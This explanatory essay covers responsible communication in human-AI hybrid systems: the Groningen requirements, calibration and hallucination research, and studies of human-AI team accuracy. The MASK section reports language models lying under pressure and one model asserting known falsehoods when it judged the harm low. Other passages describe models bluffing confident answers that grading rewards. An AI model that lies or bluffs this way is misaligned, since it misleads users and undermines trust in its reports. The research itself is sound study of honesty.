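# Responsible behaviour in human-AI hybrid systems: reliable communication, reasons and values

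## What is a hybrid system, and what does behaving responsibly require of it?

A hybrid system consists of people and AI systems that each contribute to a shared task. A radiologist who reads mammograms after a program has flagged likely abnormalities is part of one, as is anyone who drafts a letter with a chatbot. Researchers study these systems under names such as human-AI collaboration, human-AI teaming and hybrid intelligence. How well they work depends largely on communication between their members. For example, a person can misread a sound recommendation and lose its benefit, and even a careful person can unknowingly pass on a machine's mistake.

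In *Workshop on the Design of Responsible Hybrid Intelligence*, Van Leeuwen, Steging and Verheij (2023) of the University of Groningen proposed a standard for that exchange. They hold that every agent in a hybrid system should communicate correctly and reliably, and should be able to give its reasons for a belief or opinion and explain its actions in terms of the values it applies. An agent here is any person or machine in the system that says things or acts.

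### What counts as hybrid

The idea of hybrid intelligence behind the Groningen proposal goes back to *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020), written by a large, mostly Dutch group that included Verheij. The agenda defines hybrid intelligence as a combination of human and machine intelligence that augments people's abilities instead of replacing them, and that reaches goals neither could reach alone. In one of its scenarios, a remedial teacher, an educational therapist and a small humanoid robot together draw up a learning programme for a child with learning difficulties. The robot combines the adults' expertise with its own observations to suggest adjustments.

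Akata and colleagues set four aims for building such systems. Hybrid intelligence should be collaborative, meaning that AI systems work in synergy with people, which requires some model of what others on the team believe and intend. It should be adaptive, because teams, tasks and preferences change while the system is in use. It should be responsible, which they describe as behaving ethically and within legal constraints. It should also be explainable, so that people and machines can share and explain their awareness, goals and strategies. *Hybrid Intelligence for Digital Humanities* (de Boer and Stork, 2024) refers to the four aims by their initials, CARE.

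These aims can conflict. Akata and colleagues acknowledge that a system that keeps learning is harder to keep safe and reliable. It is also harder to explain, because anyone who wants to know why it gave a piece of advice in March has to reconstruct what it had learned by then.

Read strictly, their definition counts a team as hybrid intelligence only if it reaches a goal that neither member could reach alone. This excludes any team that does worse than its better member. The exclusion is a problem for studying responsible behaviour, because the conduct of failing teams most needs examining. The wider notion of a hybrid system, people and AI systems contributing to a shared task, includes those teams.

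Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use a much narrower definition with a different criterion. They count a person and a machine as a hybrid only if the person's judgement takes shape through the machine's representations. If the person could, in principle, have formed the same judgement by independent means, they call the arrangement complementary. A surgeon who operates through an augmented-reality display, with AI-generated tissue classifications fused into the view of the patient, is part of a hybrid because the display reveals boundaries and risk zones the surgeon could not otherwise perceive. A judge who weighs a reoffending score alongside independent legal reasoning is not part of a hybrid. Neither is the radiologist with the flagged mammograms, however heavily the final result depends on both the person and the machine.

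This test excludes much ordinary decision support. But it depends heavily on the words "in principle", and Baum and Laux accept that the distinction comes in degrees. They describe an intensive-care clinician who oversees an early-warning system. After long use, the clinician has come to see dangerous declines the way the system's predictive models represent them, even when overruling an alert. Baum and Laux consider this precarious because a person who is supposed to catch a machine's errors needs some way of judging that does not come from the machine. The narrow definition is therefore useful even to someone who prefers the wide one, because it identifies the cases in which the human check may no longer be separate from the system.

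Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a hybrid system. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, still find no unified account of human-AI collaboration across the fields that study it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) attributes part of the problem to writers on hybrid intelligence who waver between treating AI as a tool that extends human plans and treating it as a cognitive agent. The experimental work varies too. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 papers by features such as how team members depend on one another, who leads and how messages pass between them, and found five distinct kinds of human-AI team. One study they cite has a person and a face-recognition system decide whom to let into a restricted building, and another has two people and an AI carry out aerial reconnaissance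 photography.

Hughes and Habli doubt that findings about one such team can safely be applied to another. This counts in favour of the Groningen approach, which places its requirements on each agent rather than on the team as a whole. Those requirements can apply to any team, because every team has members who pass messages, hold beliefs and act.

### Three requirements, for people and machines alike

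Van Leeuwen, Steging and Verheij wrote their list for a one-day workshop in Munich on 27 June 2023. This date comes from RHI2023's site, *Workshop on the Design of Responsible Hybrid Intelligence* (2023); the published preface misprints the year as 2022.

A message is correct if its content is true. A source or process is reliable if its messages are true at a known and sufficient rate under stated conditions. The first requirement includes both terms, presumably because a lucky guess can be correct without making the guesser reliable. The second requirement concerns the reasons behind a message, since an agent can be right without being able to explain why. The third concerns actions, and an agent meets it if it can say which values its action served. A value is something an agent treats as worth promoting or protecting, such as privacy or prompt help.

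These requirements apply to the people in the system too. Van Leeuwen and colleagues write of agents "both human and automated", and note that people also make mistakes, hold beliefs they cannot justify, and act without considering their values or even against them. In *From human teams to hybrid intelligence teams*, Dell'Anna, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2026) complain that discussion of hybrid intelligence concentrates on the technology and neglects the human-AI ensemble. When they asked 50 researchers in the field about properties of good human teams, normativity, which concerns the norms a team works under, was among those found to be important. According to VU Amsterdam's description of the Hybrid Intelligence Centre, the ten-year Dutch research programme that supported the Munich workshop, people and machines have to be able to explain to each other what is happening and what they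 want to achieve.

The case for this symmetry is practical as well as moral. A machine that works from a person's inputs can only be as correct as those inputs allow. When a person overrules a machine without giving a reason, nobody can tell afterwards whether overruling it was a mistake.

The organisers used a person's conversation with ChatGPT, then about seven months old, to illustrate failures in reliable communication, reasons and values. The conversation contained correct and reliable elements, but also mistakes. ChatGPT's reasons could be helpful and convincing, but also irrelevant or vacuous. It referred to a system of values when it steered away from harmful or sensitive topics, yet it could erratically act against those values. These observations reflect common experience in mid-2023, not measurement, and the model's makers have long since replaced it. The example is also oddly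 one-sided for a preface that applies the same rules to people and machines. The user never does anything wrong, although users can also supply false facts, press for an answer without saying why, or ask for something that goes against values they profess.

### Where the list came from

The preface gives no source for the three requirements, but they closely resemble a list that Verheij, one of its authors, drew up six years earlier. In *Arguments for good artificial intelligence* (2018), the text of a 2017 inaugural lecture at Groningen, Verheij called for intelligent systems that give good answers, have good reasons for them and make good choices.

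The lecture criticised what Verheij called data systems, which learn from examples, unlike knowledge systems, which follow written rules. Google's location history had recorded one of Verheij's train journeys, from Amsterdam back to Groningen, as a 190-kilometre bicycle ride. A knowledge system would let the user add that people do not cycle that far in two hours. A data system gave the user no way to make such a correction and could not explain why it had mistaken the train for a bicycle. As an example of bad choices, Verheij cited Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations with users, became offensive, and went offline after 16 hours. As a remedy, Verheij proposed a new kind of program, the argumentation system, which would combine the strengths of both kinds by constructing, testing and evaluating hypotheses in a critical discussion with people. Verheij expected such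 systems to close the gap between knowledge and data by 2025.

By the time of the workshop, ChatGPT had arrived. It is a data system in the lecture's sense, but a user can correct it in plain words and ask it why, and it will answer. In 2023 the complaint was that some of the reasons given were empty, whereas in 2017 it had been that the machine could give none.

Between the lecture and the workshop, the list widened from machines to every agent in the system and became, on paper, less demanding. Verheij had asked for good reasons and good choices, whereas under the 2023 wording, agents need only be able to provide their reasons and explain their actions by their values. An official who turns down every applicant with a foreign name, and openly explains that they value keeping foreigners out, would meet the third requirement as worded. The organisers can hardly have meant to allow this, since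 they count unjustified beliefs among the failures. The requirement is more sensibly read as a way to expose reasons and values to criticism. Once an agent states a bad value, others can object to it, but the requirement does not ensure that anyone will.

The 2020 agenda already linked actions to values. Akata and colleagues wanted hybrid systems to base their deliberation on moral concepts, so that explanations could refer to values such as privacy as well as to social norms, commitments and goals.

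### Behaving responsibly, being explainable, being to blame

In the research agenda, "responsible" and "explainable" are separate aims. *Artificial intelligence as law* (Verheij, 2020) also separates them, following a manifesto by Dutch AI researchers. In that paper, explainable AI provides explanations that justify the results of black-box algorithms, while responsible AI is guided by the rules, norms and laws of society. In the workshop's list, however, two of the three requirements for responsible behaviour are requirements to explain.

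On this view, explanation is therefore only part of responsible behaviour. A program that still applies last year's income limit, and prints that limit on every refusal, is explainable because anyone can see how it reached its result. But it still sends people false messages about what they are entitled to. Conversely, a program may be right in nearly every case without giving anyone a reason.

Behaving responsibly also differs from being responsible for what happens, in the sense of deserving blame or owing compensation. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish causing an event, having a role with tasks or duties, being legally liable and being morally responsible. They separate all four from responsibility as a virtue, which concerns a person's character and attitudes. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a study of civilian harm in human-AI military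 teams, uses a similar list from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which treats virtue as the trustworthiness of a person or organisation. The three requirements are closest to responsibility as a virtue, because they describe what a trustworthy agent does whether or not anything goes wrong.

A machine could meet all three requirements and still not be something anyone can sensibly blame. Akata and colleagues left open whether machines should ever be accountable for consequences. Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, since no legal system treats them as persons and they cannot choose to act differently. If that is right, the "should" in the requirements expresses a duty for people but only a specification for machines, and the people and organisations that build and run a machine have the duty to see that it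 meets that specification.

### A claim at the benefits office

An invented welfare benefit from the field of AI and law illustrates these requirements. Trevor Bench-Capon devised it in 1993 to pay a pensioner's costs for visiting a spouse in hospital, with eligibility depending on six conditions, including the claimant's age and the distance to the hospital. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) used it to test whether neural networks learn the rules behind the decisions they imitate. They held that decision-support systems should make correct decisions and base them on a sound and transparent rationale, meaning the knowledge that can justify them. This standard covers much of the first two requirements on the machine's side.

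In those experiments the network works alone. If a benefits officer enters the facts, reads the network's recommendation and signs the letter, the two make up a hybrid system in the wide sense. Baum and Laux would presumably call them complementary, because the officer could go through the six conditions by hand. It is less certain that the officer could still do this after some years without practice.

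Correct and reliable communication starts with the officer. If the officer enters the wrong distance to the hospital, the system can apply every condition correctly and still recommend the wrong outcome. The officer also needs to know how often the system is right on the kinds of claims this office receives, in order to judge how much to rely on it. The officer must then tell the claimant the true outcome, and say if the decision is still provisional.

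A recommendation to refuse a claim should include the condition the claim fails, not just a score. A claimant who is told only that the computer refused the claim has nothing to check or dispute. An officer who overrules the system should give the same kind of reason, for instance that the claimant's own papers show a contribution missing from the record.

When the rules allow more than one decision, values guide the choice. Suppose the office may either pay at once on the claimant's word or wait for the hospital's records. Paying at once puts prompt help first, while waiting protects public money but gives the couple less privacy. Either course may be defensible, and the officer should be able to say which value decided the matter. Likewise, if a system sorts claims into those to pay now and those to hold for checks, its output should state what the sorting is meant to protect, in terms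 the officer can repeat to the person waiting for the fare.

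## When does a person or a machine communicate correctly and reliably?

Suppose the benefits officer tells a claimant, "You will probably have the money by Friday." The message may be false, or the officer may not believe it. The word "probably" may express too much or too little confidence. The claimant may also come to believe something else, for instance that Friday is certain. A message can therefore fail on truth, sincerity, stated confidence or the hearer's resulting belief, even when it succeeds on the other three.

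### Four failures, one at a time

A program reports to the officer, with 90 per cent confidence, that a claimant lives far enough from the hospital to qualify. The program is right about nine in ten such claims, and the officer interprets the figure correctly, but this claimant lives too close. The only failure is that the answer is false. Nobody has behaved badly, because any source that gives answers under uncertainty will sometimes be wrong.

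Sincerity is the only thing missing when someone tries to lie but is accidentally right. Suppose an officer who wants to close the counter tries to deceive a claimant by saying that the deadline has probably passed, while believing that it has not. The claimant gains a true belief because the deadline in fact passed yesterday, and "probably" is fair because most claims of that age are late.

The program's stated confidence can be wrong even when its answer is right. Suppose it labels a claimant "certainly" eligible, and the claimant is eligible, but only six in ten of the claimants it labels this way are. An experienced officer knows this and checks anyway, so no harm follows, but a new officer would not know how often the label is wrong.

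An officer truthfully and sincerely tells a claimant that the office pays four in five similar claims within a week. The claimant takes this as a promise and borrows the train fare.

Löschke (2025) argues in *Credible LLMs* that reliability is not enough for an adviser. We can rely on a thing just by planning around its behaviour, but advice is supposed to give the hearer reasons. A credible adviser is therefore both knowledgeable and truthful. Löschke turns truthfulness into rules for a language model: it should not nudge the hearer towards a course of action, tell people what they want to hear, or feign expertise. These rules are useful because we can check whether a model follows them without settling whether it cares about truth. But a model could follow all of them and still leave the hearer far too confident in its advice.

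### Measuring stated confidence

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, borrow an example from the statistician A. P. Dawid. On the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 70 per cent of the time, and the same holds for every other percentage. Calibration is a property of a series of messages, so one wet or dry day cannot show that a forecast of 70 per cent was wrong.

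The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bands by stated confidence, takes the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bands:

ECE = Σ (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Here is an invented run of 100 answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × weight |
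|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 50 | 95% | 40 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 60–80% | 30 | 70% | 21 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 40–60% | 20 | 50% | 12 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.020 |

The error is 0.095, so stated confidence differs from accuracy by 9.5 percentage points on average. The agent is overconfident in the top band and underconfident in the bottom one, but these gaps do not cancel out because the formula ignores their direction.

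An agent can have a low calibration error and still be uninformative. If this agent, which was right 73 times in 100, had attached "73 per cent" to every answer, its calibration error would have been zero, but nobody could have told from its messages which answers to check. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) therefore add a measure of discrimination, the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The agent in the table scores about 0.60 if all answers within a band are treated as equally confident and ties count as half.

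### Where confident falsehoods come from

For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and the third offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three gave wrong answers instead of declining to answer. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

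Part of the explanation lies in pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, when it learns which words are likely to follow which in a huge body of text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so the model can handle cases it has never seen, but birthdays have no pattern to learn. If the text mentions someone's birthday too rarely, the model learns only a range of plausible dates and picks one when it writes a sentence. That sentence looks just like one about a birthday the text mentions often, such as Einstein's.

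Kalai and colleagues turn this into a mathematical bound. They imagine using the model as a classifier that sorts statements, half of them valid and half errors, into the two kinds. The share of errors in the model's own output must then be at least about twice the share of statements it would sort wrongly:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − δ

The second term is small for birthdays, since each has 364 wrong dates. Pretraining tends to shrink the last term, δ, which measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text. For facts without a pattern, the bound simplifies to an error rate of at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if its training text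 contains no errors. The idea comes from Alan Turing's method of estimating what a sample has missed. For example, a naturalist who has caught many species only once can expect many others to be still uncaught.

An earlier version of this result appeared in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala. In that title, "calibrated" describes the probabilities a model assigns to pieces of text, not the confidence it expresses in words. A model may spread its probabilities over 365 dates as the evidence warrants and still print one date without a hedge. The "must" does not apply to every finished product. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the 2025 paper, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. This leaves the question of why so many confident falsehoods remain after later training,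 which is partly meant to remove them.

Models also make errors because they copy mistakes from their training text and because they process text in chunks rather than letters, which makes counting letters hard. Over ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "two" or "three" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK".

### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame models' bluffing on the way developers grade them. If an exam has no penalty for wrong answers, a student who is stuck on a hard question should always write something. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but under its grading guide an honest admission could still score lower than a fair answer with factual errors. Developers choose data, methods and models partly by these scores, so on this account they select for bluffing.

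A penalty changes the sums. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. An agent with probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points from answering. That is more than zero only if

*p* > *L* ÷ (1 + *L*)

With no penalty for errors, any chance of being right justifies a guess. A penalty of 1 point raises the confidence needed to answer to 50 per cent, a penalty of 3 to 75 per cent, and a penalty of 9 to 90 per cent. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty of 3 as 2.) An agent that is 60 per cent sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering when the penalty is 1, but loses 0.6 when it is 3.

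The way a test is graded can change which model ranks higher. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They found that o4-mini got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, GPT-5-mini ranks higher, with −5 points per hundred questions against −56 for o4-mini.

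They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, so that a model can judge when to guess and when to decline. They tested this on four leading models of the time with a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary accuracy grading, the safeguard lowered every model's score, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised all four models' scores at every penalty tested. Without the safeguard, all four guessed so freely at penalties of 3 and 9 that they would have scored higher by never answering, even though the question stated the penalty.

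This shows that stated penalties would make a known fix worth adopting. It does not show that accuracy grading caused the guessing, which may have other causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the point about grading but adds that training on human feedback rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct, and that models cannot tell gaps in their own knowledge from inherently ambiguous questions. GPT-5-mini is also evidence against a strong version of the argument. It declined 63 per cent of the questions, although OpenAI produced it while the usual leaderboards still rewarded guessing, so developers can resist the incentive. Most of those refusals avoided errors. When the researchers told the model to guess anyway, it gave about six more right answers and 56 more wrong ones per hundred questions.

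Kalai and colleagues also concede that people who use chatbots rarely say how sure they want an answer to be, so tests without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use. They acknowledge too that sorting answers into right, wrong and declined leaves out hedged answers and treats all errors alike. A wrong capacity limit for a lift, for example, does more harm than a made-up acronym.

### Error rates in 2026

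Judging by the scores from the February 2026 runs behind that experiment, Gemini 3 Pro answered 28 per cent of the SimpleQA questions wrongly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 about 30 per cent, GPT-5 44 per cent and xAI's Grok 4 47 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 71 per cent and hardly ever declined to answer. Claude Opus 4.5 was right on only 37 per cent, but declined to answer about a third of the questions.

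In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) present a test that penalises errors, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law and health. Its main index runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. When the test launched in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

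The test also measures a hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it fails to answer correctly. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57 per cent of questions right, and a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 17 per cent. The website Live in the Future reported hallucination rates of 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. By these figures, GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to about 37 per cent of all the questions, even though it was the most accurate model.

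These rates come from questions chosen to be hard, so they are weak evidence of how often a chatbot misleads someone who asks an everyday question. Comparing them over time is also risky. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy, and most scores fell even though no model had got worse. Newer models do not always decline to answer more often. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

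Calibration error cannot replace such counts. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and gives every answer 0 per cent confidence has a calibration error of zero.

### Telling a lie from a mistake

None of these tests measures sincerity. An agent can give a wrong answer by honest mistake, or a right answer that it would have reversed under other instructions. Judging sincerity requires knowing what the agent believes, and it is controversial whether a language model believes anything.

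*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a working definition of a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to say otherwise. A lie is a statement that differs from that belief, made so that someone will accept it as true. The test has 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable fact. One prompt puts the model under pressure, for example by giving it a role in which the truth is inconvenient. Separately, the researchers ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two related questions as a further check if the answer is yes or no. Another language model then extracts the claim from each response. The researchers measure honesty by comparing the pressured statement with the neutral answer, and accuracy by comparing the neutral answer with the facts.

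Ren and colleagues list lie rates for ten models, ranging from 27 per cent of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). When the researchers took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its last statement had been true, its answers matched their verdict in 84 per cent of cases. This supports their claim that they had measured more than confusion.

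Later models do better, though not uniformly. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public leaderboard of mostly 2025 models, lists honesty scores ranging from 42 to about 96 per cent. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic report from spring 2026, gives 95 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview and 90 for Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic found the later Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models. It more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false if it judged the harm to be low. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a 2026 preview of a one-person project, tested seven newer models. Most still fit the earlier pattern in which larger models are less honest, but two were far more honest than their size would predict.

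The leaderboard scores somewhat overstate how often the models tell the truth. They count every response that is not a lie, including evasions and cases where the model has no stable belief, which make up between a quarter and a third of responses. A model with a score of 96 may therefore have plainly told the truth in only about two thirds of cases. Bluffing also doesn't count as lying under this definition, because a model that firmly states a date without having a settled view on it has not contradicted any belief. Anthropic describes a "surprising number" of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. A test of lying can miss such overconfidence. MASK also does not measure deception by omission.

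Some of the prompts order the model to defend a falsehood, which raises the question of whose lie it is. If an official tells a program to falsely assure claimants that no deadline applies, the official fails the first requirement by giving the order, and the program then fails it too if it complies.

### What the hearer comes to believe

Steyvers and colleagues studied how well language models convey the reliability of their answers to people. They recruited 301 people in the United States and showed each of them 40 questions, each with a language model's answer and explanation. The participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Some saw multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. The researchers also recorded each model's internal confidence, the probability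 it assigned to its answer, but did not show it to participants.

The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did not do much better than chance, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, these readers mostly erred by trusting the answers too much. The models' internal confidence contained useful information about their likely errors that readers did not get from the explanations.

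The overconfidence may be partly due to the study's design. The researchers spread the questions across all levels of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50 to 63 per cent of them, and participants used to better performance would naturally guess too high. This does not explain the poor discrimination, because participants could trust every answer too much and still tell good answers from bad ones.

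In another experiment the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those that began "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised people's confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations, which had a median length of 115 words for GPT-3.5, and 0.57 with only the answer and the model's stated confidence, which took about nine words. The difference was not statistically significant. A developer who makes a chatbot more thorough may therefore increase people's trust in it without giving them better grounds for that trust.

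Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, with "not sure" where it was low and "sure" where it was high. Both calibration and discrimination improved. This was a simulation on ratings already collected, with models that are now old and participants who mostly lacked expertise in the subjects. Still, it suggests that matching the wording to the model's internal confidence is a simple way to close part of the gap. In this study, though, people did not then make better decisions.

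### How well people judge their own answers

People's stated confidence in a hybrid system needs the same scrutiny as a machine's. When psychologists ask people to state, as a percentage, how confident they are in their own answers, they usually find overconfidence on hard questions and some underconfidence on easy ones. The study by Steyvers and colleagues concerned confidence in a machine's answers, but it also hints indirectly at people's overconfidence in their own. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants could replace the model's answer with their own. When they did, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39 per cent of the time. Presumably they overruled the model because they trusted their own judgement more.

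Feedback probably matters a good deal in learning how much confidence to express. Kalai and colleagues remark that people bluff in exams too, and learn the value of admitting doubt from hard experience outside school. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but a benefits officer who wrongly refuses a claim may never hear of it unless the claimant appeals. The officer therefore has little chance to learn how reliable their own certainty is.

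In *Computer Says*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma ask doctors who work with AI to show epistemic humility, by which they mean recognising the limits of one's knowledge and being willing to tell others about them. They distinguish this from false modesty and warn that too much caution when the evidence is very strong can mislead as badly as overconfidence. They want medical programs to prompt doctors to justify their judgements and point out missing data, and they want both sides to treat a disagreement as a sign of uncertainty rather than of error. The benefits office could do something similar by having officers record how sure they are when they sign a decision, then checking a sample of those decisions each year, including refusals that nobody appealed.

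## Does reliable communication make the human and the machine reliable together?

Suppose a program answers yes-or-no questions about benefit claims and gets 90 out of 100 right. An officer reads each answer and overrides 20 of them. Eight of these overrides correct an error, but the other 12 turn a right answer into a wrong one. The team scores 90 + 8 − 12 = 86, so the office would have done better to use the program's answers unchanged. If the officer overrides only 10 answers, correcting eight errors and introducing two, the team scores 90 + 8 − 2 = 96.

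The weaker team may have communicated well. The program may have given its record truthfully, and the officer may have sincerely believed in every correction. The officer catches eight of the program's ten errors in both cases, but objects to 12 right answers in the weaker team and only two in the other. In a yes-or-no task, overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides are right. When there are more than two possible answers, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another.

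A better machine makes this harder because it leaves fewer errors to catch. Suppose the officer in the weaker team still catches 80 per cent of errors and wrongly overrides about 13 per cent of right answers. With a program that gets 80 out of 100 right, the officer raises the score to 85.3. With one that gets 98 right, the officer lowers the score from 98 to 86.5, so improving the program by 18 points improves the team's score by only about one.

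### Teams and their better member

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine results measured on different scales, they used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

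Teams performed worse than their better member by 0.27 when people had to choose between fixed options, but better by 0.19 when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

Teams beat both the person and the AI when the person was better at the task (by 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (by 0.54). In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 per cent accurate, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. When the same researchers used pictures of birds, people were 81 per cent accurate, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.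 Part of the pattern may also arise because a weaker AI leaves more errors for people to correct.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35. The confidence interval for this shortfall overlaps with the earlier one, so this is no evidence that teams have got worse. Only 171 of the results include a score for the AI alone, so most of this literature cannot show whether the person improved on the machine.

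Results vary widely around the averages, and some recent teams outperformed both the human and the AI working alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people who answered questions with AI partners got 81.7 per cent right, compared with little more than a third for the people alone and about three quarters for the best AI on each team. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that reviewers of court cases generally did better with an AI assistant than either the reviewers or the assistant did alone. The reviewers followed some bad recommendations but gained more from good ones.

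### Advice, conversation and independent judgement

In most of these experiments the AI gives advice and the person decides. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines how people handled disagreement with the AI in ten datasets of this kind, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted them, people switched only 34 per cent of the time if it was right, and kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong. Mostly sticking to their first judgement protected them from bad advice but also led them to reject much of the good advice.

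Berger and colleagues propose a different procedure. One person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. If *h* is each person's accuracy, *m* is the machine's, and all three make errors independently, then

team accuracy = *hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*m*

The team is right when the first person and the machine are both right, or when only one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one. If people are right 80 per cent of the time and the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, the team is right 92.8 per cent of the time. The second person has to look at 26 cases in 100.

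Real errors are not independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71 per cent of disputes when it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47 per cent when it was wrong. Even so, the procedure beat ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, mainly because the AI was right much more often than not. These results come from recombining judgements that people had already made, so they do not account for how colleagues might act differently if they knew they were part of such a procedure. The procedure also takes more work, since between 22 and 49 per cent of cases needed a second person.

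Conversation may also help. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with a language model. Alone, people got 55.5 per cent right, GPT-4o 71 per cent, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B 39 per cent. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 points, and the pair outperformed GPT-4o alone. Even Llama raised it by 16 points. With Llama, people went from a wrong answer to a right one on 25 per cent of questions and from right to wrong on about 12 per cent. They also improved on questions the AI could not solve alone, so they were not simply copying its answers.

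Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older set of experiments, in which 1,621 people received AI advice with explanations but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people alone. This suggests that the ability to question the machine matters, although the two datasets also differ in their tasks and models. In the conversations, people who were better at inferring the AI's knowledge worked better with it, but they were no better at solving the problems alone. An office may therefore choose the wrong supervisors for a program if it picks the caseworkers who do best unaided.

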